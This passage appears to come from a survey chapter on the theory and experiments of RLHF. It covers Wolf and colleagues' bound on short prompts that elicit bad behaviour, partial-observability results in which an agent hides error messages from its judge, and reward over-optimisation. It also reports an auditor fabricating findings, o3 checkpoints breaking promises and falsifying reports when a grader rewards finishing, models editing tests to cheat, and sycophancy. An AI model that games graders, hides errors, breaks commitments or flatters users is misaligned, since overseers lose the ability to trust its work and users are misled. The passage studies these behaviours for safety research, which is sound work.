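A very rare answer is more worrying if an attacker can make it common. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved conditions under which some prompt will do this. They give each sentence a score for a particular behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

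P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊.

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model has seen any prompt. The theorem makes two assumptions about P₋. Its average score must stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever text comes first. Its text must also remain distinguishable from that of P₊, so that each further sentence drawn from P₋ provides, on average, more than a fixed amount d of evidence for P₋ over P₊. Wolf and colleagues write this amount as β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.

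Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt of

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / d

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt is a run of text of the kind P₋ would write. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by roughly e^d. The odds start near α, so they become even after about log(1/α)/d sentences. After that, the model continues almost as P₋ would.

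This result is serious because the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. For Llama models and two behaviours, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log(1/α) was between 18 and 30, which puts α between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion, and that d was between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of between one and seven sentences. Making the bad component 1,000 times rarer would add 6.9/d sentences, which is less than one and a half. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one would lengthen the required prompt by the same amount.

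The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much RLHF helps. If a reward gap of 5 at β = 1 reduced α by a factor of e^5, the attacker would need 5/d more sentences, or at most one. This assumes that training doesn't change d, but Wolf and colleagues estimated that d was about five times larger in an RLHF model than in the base model. They conjecture that RLHF may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

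Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, so describing a model as a mixture of the two assumes very little. The strong assumption is that the bad part stays bad after every possible prompt. A model that reliably recognised prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, and refused to continue them, would have no such component. Nobody can extract a model's true components to check, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of the model fine-tuned to misbehave as a stand-in for P₋.

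The prompt might also be too long to use. If log(1/α) were 10,000 and d were 5, the prompt would need about 2,000 sentences. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could act as a guardrail. The theorem applies to any training method that leaves α above zero, so, like support preservation, it gives no reason to prefer supervised fine-tuning to RLHF.

### Many people, one reward

So far the reward has been a given, but people disagree, and RLHF fits a single reward to all their votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average satisfaction this can lose. In their model, each person assigns every answer a utility u between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability

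σ(s × (u(x) − u(y))).

The number s measures how reliably people choose what they value more. Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is not the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty. If people choose the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, s is log 99, or about 4.6.

A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. Both policies have the same limit on KL divergence from the starting model. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people may get half the average utility they could have had.

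They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, a method described in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Nash learning doesn't give each answer a score. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in head-to-head votes, as in a two-player game, and the KL penalty guarantees that there is exactly one such equilibrium. The results depend on the quantity

D = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

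which is about 2.34 when s = 4.6.

| Setting | Distortion of RLHF | Distortion of Nash learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit on KL divergence | More than D, at most D² (2.34 to 5.5) | D (2.34) |
| Limited KL divergence | Can grow exponentially with s | D (2.34) |
| Limited KL divergence, with the two answers in a pair not chosen independently | No upper limit | D (2.34) |

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model. If each person votes only once, no method can guarantee better than D, even with unlimited voters. For example, suppose 18.7% of people value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81.3% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With s = 4.6, the minority almost always votes for A and the majority votes against it about 61% of the time, so A wins half its contests. Every other pair also splits evenly. The votes therefore can't distinguish A from the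 other answers, even though A's average utility is 0.187 and theirs is 0.081. This information is lost because σ flattens out, so people who care ten times as much about an answer aren't ten times as likely to vote for it.

RLHF can do worse than this because its rewards depend on which answers people happened to compare. Take three answers, A, B and C, and again let s = 4.6.

| Group | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
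| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Suppose almost every comparison involves C. B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time, so B gets a slightly higher reward. This does no harm if the policy can choose C. But if the starting model almost never produces C and the KL limit keeps it that way, the policy has to choose between A and B. RLHF then favours B, even though B has about a fifth of A's average utility. Nash learning compares A and B directly, and A wins about 70% of those votes.

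The exponential result depends on this kind of mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. The pipeline of Ouyang and colleagues is closer to the matching case, because contractors ranked answers that the models had produced. Reusing comparisons collected for another model is closer to the mismatched case. The analysis also treats each prompt separately and assumes that the reward fits the votes as well as possible, so it doesn't account for the errors or benefits of generalising between prompts. Distortion measures only user satisfaction, so an answer that delights every user but harms a bystander has a distortion of 1.

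### The claimed trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* for a broader limit on learning from a diverse population, which they call the alignment trilemma. No RLHF system, they claim, can simultaneously represent everyone's values, be robust to attacks and changed conditions, and remain feasible to train.

- A policy is ε-representative if the average value people place on it is within ε of the value estimated from the reward model.
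- A policy is δ-robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ over a set of possible disturbances, its average value stays above some minimum.
- Training is tractable if the data and computation it needs grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

According to Sahoo and colleagues, the number of operations needed to get ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001 for a global population grows like 2^k, where k is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. At k = 50, 2^k is about a quadrillion.

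The paper claims to prove this but contains only an informal statement and rough estimates of the computation required. The reasoning rests partly on a standard result, that finding the worst possible disturbance is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time. However, the paper defines robustness by the probability of failure over a set of disturbances, and anyone who can sample from that set can estimate the probability. Checking a δ of 0.001 would take about 3,000 samples, by the same arithmetic as for InstructGPT's test prompts.

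The estimate for representativeness has a similar problem, since it grows with population size. A random sample of about 18,500 people is enough to measure the average value of one given policy to within 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Training a good policy is harder than checking a finished one, so this doesn't refute the trilemma. But the exponential requirement doesn't follow from the definitions alone, and a proof would have to show where it comes from.

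Sahoo and colleagues also argue that developers currently give up representativeness, because they collect only 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons from similar people when global coverage would take at least 10 million. That range is too low even for early work, since Stiennon and colleagues used about 65,000 comparisons in 2020. The complaint about similar people is fairer, as InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors. Sahoo and colleagues accept that worst-case reasoning may overstate the difficulty and that they haven't tested the claim on real systems, so the trilemma is for now a conjecture about trade-offs.

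### Judges who see only part of what happened

A single judge with consistent values can also give misleading feedback if they can't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with the favourable case, in which the judge sees everything and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Earlier researchers had proved that unlimited comparisons then reveal the value of every possible course of events, up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so the comparisons identify the best policy.

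Now suppose that the judge sees only O(h), some part of the full history h. The judge forms a belief B(h′ | O(h)) about which history h′ really took place, and compares expected values under that belief. If G(h) is the true value of a history, then RLHF with unlimited data learns

G_obs(h) = Σ B(h′ | O(h)) × G(h′), summed over all histories h′.

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that is best by G, the true value of a history, with the RLHF policy, which is best by G_obs, how good the history looks to the judge. They prove that if neither policy is best on both measures, the RLHF policy must show at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, it makes the judge overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would. In *overjustification*, it gives up real value so that the judge underestimates its results less.

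The proof rests on a piece of bookkeeping. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

The RLHF policy has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value. The judge's average overestimate must therefore be larger for the RLHF policy, or the average underestimate smaller. "Deceptive" refers to the judge's false beliefs, and the theorem assumes nothing about the model's intentions.

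Their main example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log the judge reads. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 4, skipping the installation is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −1. A failure with a hidden error is worth −3, which is worse because the user doesn't find out. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the installation or that it hid an error. A trusting judge thinks there is a 10% chance that it hid an error, and so values an empty log at −0.3.

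| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Install and show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 1.85 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.3 |

RLHF picks the policy that hides errors, although it is worth a third as much as the honest one. It picks the honest policy instead if the judge thinks the chance of a hidden error is more than one in three, because an empty log then looks worse than a visible failure. Lang and colleagues calculated such a threshold for their own version of the example, and the simulated agents switched policies exactly there. If the judge is too suspicious, the agent shows too much. In another example, the judge doubts that a silent installation took place, so the agent fills the log with details the user would rather not see.

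An algorithm that knows what the judge can't see could correct for some of this. But even if it knows the judge's beliefs perfectly, it can learn only averages of G under those beliefs from the judge's choices. It can't detect any change to G that leaves all these averages the same. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent had turned error messages off. The comparisons can't distinguish the values of those two cases, so the algorithm may assign a high value to turning error messages off. Lang and colleagues tested four small cases in which ordinary RLHF missed the best policy. The corrected version found it in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. They also proved that where no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned values.

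This theorem assumes unlimited data and ignores the KL penalty. It also applies only when the judge's mistaken beliefs change which policy is best, and it gives no estimate of how much value is lost. But its central condition has become more realistic over time. InstructGPT's contractors could read each answer in full, even if they couldn't tell whether every claim was true. Someone who judges a software agent by a summary of 249 turns is much closer to the judge in the theorem. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same judgements.

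*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) derives a related limit from information theory. Cao models feedback as a chain that runs from what people want, through their limited judgement, to the label they give. The label can't contain more information about the goal than the judgement does. More comparisons can therefore give a more exact measure of the judgement without giving more information about the goal. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely goals, so specifying one takes 10 bits, and the judgement carries 4 bits of information about the goal. By Fano's inequality, the standard result that Cao uses, any learner then picks the wrong goal at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10 = 50% of the time, however many labels it has. Cao's proof covers a specially constructed family of problems, so it gives no error rate for real contractors. Judges may also favour the wrong answer even when they see everything.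 *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this case for flattery.

### When good behaviour carries over to new prompts

A guarantee for RLHF has to cover prompts that training didn't include. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove one for new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. Let J(π) be a policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty, averaged over all prompts from that source. They show that, with high probability,

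J(best policy) − J(policy trained on n prompts) ≤ C / √n,

leaving out some logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the bound, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many.

The result depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the reward is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer: r(x, y) = θ\* · φ(x, y). The second is *feature coverage*, which requires answers to the training prompts to vary in nearly all the ways that answers to new prompts do. Any variation they miss must shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

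The slope of the training objective shows why it works. For these policies the slope is V(θ\* − θ), where θ is the set of weights the policy has learned, θ\* is the correct set, and V measures how much each feature varies among the answers to the training prompts. At the end of training the slope is zero, so θ can be wrong only about features that never varied. For example, if the available answers never differed in whether they gave a source, the policy learns nothing about the value of giving sources. Feature coverage ensures that such gaps matter little on new prompts. Li and colleagues then show that replacing one training prompt with another barely changes the trained policy's score on any prompt, so performance in training reliably predicts performance on new prompts. The bound doesn't grow with the number of features, which matters because language models have a great many.

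This explains how RLHF could generalise, but it is far from a guarantee for a real assistant. The biggest gap is that Li and colleagues give the algorithm the true rewards. The n in their bound is the number of prompts, and their setup has no human comparisons, mistaken judges or reward model. They also prove that, under a stricter form of coverage, enough prompts let the algorithm recover θ\* exactly with high probability. No one could expect exact recovery from the judgements of contractors who agree 73% of the time. Their conclusion that RLHF can generalise from limited feedback is therefore too strong.

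The optimisation part of the theorem is also loose. Li and colleagues suggest n² steps of ordinary gradient ascent to reach the 1/√n rate, or n⁴ steps for the version that uses one prompt at a time. With the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used, that would be about a billion steps for the first method and nearly 10^18 for the second. Real training may do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't explain why. Li and colleagues tested the predicted rates only in small simulations, with 24 or 32 dimensions. They warn that relying on the linear assumption in safety-critical uses could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

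InstructGPT's results with customers who had contributed no training data are broadly consistent with the theorem, as are the news summaries from a model trained only on Reddit posts. Feature coverage is least plausible for unfamiliar languages and for prompts designed to be unlike the training data.

### Worst cases and typical behaviour

The positive and negative theorems don't contradict each other, because a model can do well on average and still fail on a particular prompt. If a model fails on one prompt in a million and loses one point of value each time, its average loss is 0.000001. With 31,000 prompts, 1/√n is about 0.006, so even with C = 1 the generalisation bound is thousands of times larger than that loss and can't rule out such a failure. Most users would never encounter it, but an attacker who had found the prompt could trigger it every time.

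The theorem of Wolf and colleagues is the result most relevant to whether RLHF is fragile. It would be strong evidence of fragility if a prompt of a few sentences were enough to elicit bad behaviour, but not if it took thousands. We can't tell from the theorem which is the case without measuring α and d on the model in question, so attacks on real models are better evidence. The generalisation bound is evidence against fragility, but only for new prompts that resemble the training prompts.

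Support preservation is a reason to think RLHF is insufficient. A rate of 67 bad answers in ten million may be tolerable when the answers are rude remarks but too high when they are instructions that could kill people. For such instructions, the developer needs a separate safeguard that can block an answer outright. Support preservation doesn't show that RLHF is fragile, because it gives an attacker no easy way to get the remaining bad answers.

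The results on distortion and hidden events also concern insufficiency, but here the problem is that the comparisons lack information. A model could learn from them perfectly, keep what it learned under every attack, and still do the wrong thing. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. Nash learning would reduce the losses from disagreement, though not below D when each person votes once. For hidden events, the judges need to see more of what the model did, and this need grows as models take on longer tasks.

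## Experiments on optimising a learned reward too far

Most of the theorems above take the reward as given, or assume that it fits people's votes as well as possible. A real reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes. Reinforcement learning then favours any answer with a high score, even if the score is a mistake.

### Why an accurate reward model can mislead

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons held back from its training. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of such comparisons. But these comparisons involve typical answers, whereas the trained policy gives answers selected for their high scores. Top-scoring answers are much more likely to be overrated, because being overrated is one way for an answer to get a top score.

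Suppose a reward model's score for each answer is the answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Given two random answers, the model picks the better one 75% of the time. If it scores 1,000 answers to one prompt and we keep the highest-scoring one, that answer's score is on average 4.6 above the mean, but only 2.3 of that is true quality and the rest is error. With a perfect reward model, the chosen answer's true quality would average 3.2 above the mean.

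Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for this case:

expected quality above the mean = score above the mean × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

With this problem alone, a higher score would still always mean higher expected quality, though the gains would be smaller than the scores suggest. But quality can fall once the policy reaches answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy may keep lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

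### A reward model in place of people

To find the point where quality starts to fall, researchers have to measure true quality many times during optimisation, and human votes are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They called it the gold model and defined its score as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of those labels. The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

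The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The policy doesn't change, but the selected answers come from a different distribution, whose KL divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n = 1,000. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs.

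With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. Two curves fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

The researchers fitted the constants α and β to the data separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how fast quality rises at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the curves give these values.

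| d | KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.4 | 9.0 |

Best-of-n quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 5. The gain falls to zero at d = 10, and beyond that the answers are worse than with no optimisation. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, at about d = 8,100, which is far beyond any realistic run. This doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because its fitted constants differ from those for best-of-n. If β were 0.5 instead, its curve would peak at d = 2.7 and return to zero at d = 7.4.

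The example is also unrealistic for best-of-n, because reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. They had chosen the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, so the larger run tested its predictions, and they held up. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

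For the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did. The same KL divergence can therefore be safe with one method and excessive with another. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

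### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models were more resistant to over-optimisation. With both methods, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, and for reinforcement learning a single α fitted every size. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at α²/(4β), so if α is 1, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the peak from 2.5 to 5.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy exploited the proxy's mistakes little or no more than a smaller one. They compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better. These results are reassuring, but they come from only two sizes of a model from 2020. The researchers warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model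 might not follow these curves.

Training reward models on more comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000. Below that, models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the original set made no difference.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment with newer models and proposed a formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could achieve on 128 new prompts. This peak grew as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

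This growth is very slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, and on the fitted curve another gain of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. That is a long extrapolation, and it depends on which curve is used. The tests favoured √(log M) for the larger proxies, but for the smallest proxy log M fits almost as well (it explains 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2%). With log M, the same gain would take 150 million comparisons.

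Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws averages at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If only a fraction p of those answers suit the current prompt, and K is the permitted KL divergence, then

gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

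When K is small, quality grows with the square root of the KL divergence. When K is large, the information in the comparisons is used up, so moving further from the starting policy brings no more real improvement. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K only in proportion to log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by about 2.3.

The model assumes that comparisons give no information about answers that weren't compared, which is clearly untrue of a neural network that generalises. Its prediction still held for new prompts, and also when noise changed about a third of the labels. But the experiment used best-of-n and a calculated version of the ideal policy π\*, and the researchers didn't train a policy or collect human votes. For RLHF, the experiment is good evidence that returns from data diminish, but weaker evidence of the exact rate at which they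 do.

### Biases that the policy can find

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements of the answers to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve.

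These policies exaggerated length, among other features, particularly in smaller models and those kept close to their starting point. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the quality the model achieved at each KL divergence, but it didn't fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Length is therefore probably only one of several shortcuts, and penalising it leaves the others available.

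In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately. One version used a score for how concerning the findings were, and another used a yes-or-no reward for targets with a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions that it hadn't established.

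Rosu and Wang then had a judge model compare two investigations of the same target. This method was more robust, but they also had to include targets with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. When these targets made up half of each training batch, the finished auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The judges were AI models, so the experiment doesn't measure the biases of reward models trained on human votes. It does show that a current model still exploits the gap between a plausible scoring rule and the behaviour its developers want, and that changing how developers collect judgements can narrow this gap.

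### How well the remedies work

Gao and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning runs with KL penalties of different strengths. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, much like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy score at each distance but not the gold score, so the proxy became more misleading. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

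A KL penalty can keep a policy from going past the point where its true performance peaks, but in these experiments it didn't raise the peak. To choose the right penalty strength, a developer has to know roughly where the peak is. The proxy score keeps rising past that point, so the developer needs new human judgements or some other independent measure to find it.

Developers can train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores, such as by taking the average or the lowest. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. In the earlier example, where quality and error each had a variance of 1, suppose the reward models share half of the error variance and the other half is specific to each. Averaging five models cuts the specific part from 0.5 to 0.1, and the total error variance from 1 to 0.6. An answer's expected quality is then 62.5% of its score advantage instead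 of 50%. Even an unlimited number of models would only raise this to 67%.

Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors, since a preference for long answers in the data will affect them all. Aouad and colleagues cite one study reporting that ensembles of reward models help to mitigate over-optimisation, and another, by Eisenstein and colleagues in 2023, concluding that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

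**Fresh comparisons** of the new policy's answers deal with the cause more directly, because the retrained reward model then has data on the kind of answer it was misjudging. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in every round, the total is k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)), or

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k).

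The extra rounds add βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and d = 10, four rounds give 9.1 instead of 7.7. These figures are calculated, as Gao and colleagues didn't run the experiment. They expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short. Under the formula, extra rounds don't reduce the part of the error that α captures, which comes from ordinary noise in the scores.

These remedies all bring the learned reward closer to the judgements it was trained on. In the gold-model experiments, those judgements were correct by definition, so the results don't cover the mistakes that real judges make. Retraining on real judgements would reproduce those mistakes.

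### Whether training can teach a model to seek approval

In the examples so far, the policy did not need to represent where the reward comes from in order to exploit it. A policy can write longer answers just because training made long answers more likely. A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to work out what its grader rewards and to do that, whatever the task. The grader may be a reward model, a program or another monitor.

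Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models and conceal that it was doing so, as a test case for people who audit models. Its existence doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a model.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and the longer paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in a real training run. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one transcript, a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

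Such transcripts are suggestive, but a capable model may treat a statement about graders in its prompt as a test. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. These documents described what graders reward but never how AI models respond.

The measurement needs two copies of the model. One learns that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that users prefer the alternative, and the other learns the reverse. The result is

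grader gap = rate of the style in the first copy − rate of the style in the second copy.

A positive gap means that the model favours what the grader rewards over what users want. The documents have to make these conflict, because a model that has only learned what the grader rewards might otherwise treat the two as the same.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They tested three coding styles and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three. When the conflict was between two of these other parties, the gap changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints weren't simply more responsive to anything they read in the documents.

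The next experiment involved a conflict over honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
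| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Telling the model that OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty barely changed this as long as the grader rewarded finishing, but telling it that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. The same pattern appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports. This kind of honesty could disappear whenever the model concluded that nobody was grading for it.

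To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The measurement usually identified whom each version was trained to please, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also measured models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. For one coding style, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that cheated. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

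The o3 evidence comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was less consistent on two of the four main coding tests. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in another model might only mean that its documents hadn't taken effect.

The training also differed from RLHF on human comparisons. The o3 run was aimed at capability, included no safety training, and used automated graders to score the model's work. In RLHF, the score comes from a reward model fitted to human votes, often for a conversation with no single correct result. Coding tasks contain obvious clues about what earns a reward, such as tests the code has to pass, while a request for advice contains fewer. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. They suggest that a chat model trained with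 RLHF may be most aware of what is rewarded in conversations, but they didn't test one. Their results show that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but don't establish whether RLHF does.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model of reward-seeking, which suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough.

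Suppose 10,000 training steps are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, and each kind has its own trick for scoring well. The model can practise each trick in only 100 steps, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can raise its score in all 10,000.

RLHF shares some of the same conditions, since one reward model scores answers to nearly every kind of prompt. The KL penalty counteracts their effect. If reward-seeking reasoning starts with a probability of one in a million and its reward is 2 points higher than that of the alternatives, the reweighting formula with a penalty weight of 1 raises its probability under the ideal policy to only about 7 in a million. A weaker penalty or a larger advantage would raise it much more. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by measuring the grader gap on conversations instead of code at successive checkpoints of an RLHF run.

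## Experiments on flattery and persuasion of human judges

The gold-model experiments left out the mistakes that human judges make. People can rate an answer too highly because it repeats what they already believe or because it makes a wrong conclusion look right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how highly the reward model scores it. New human votes can reveal a gap between the score and people's approval. A gap between approval and correctness is harder to notice, because answers that wrongly win approval can also fool developers who check them by hand.

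The gap between what judges approve and what is correct exists before any RLHF. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. In their own experiment, a model argued for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Even when the model had only had supervised fine-tuning, the readers were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

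### Flattery in human preference data

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument or a poem more if the user claimed to like it and less if they claimed to dislike it. When the researchers challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer lowered the assistants' accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

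These assistants are long out of date, but researchers who blame RLHF for sycophancy still cite the study's analysis of human votes. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. The researchers then fitted

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

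where φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight that judges give the feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-back choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

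Sharma and colleagues also tested how well judges resist persuasive falsehoods. They collected 266 misconceptions and instructed a model to agree with each one convincingly, keeping the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Claude 2's reward model, trained on both human and AI judgements, scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test shows that judges can favour persuasive falsehoods, but not that RLHF would train a model to produce them, because an ordinary policy isn't instructed to flatter and doesn't get 4,096 attempts at each answer.

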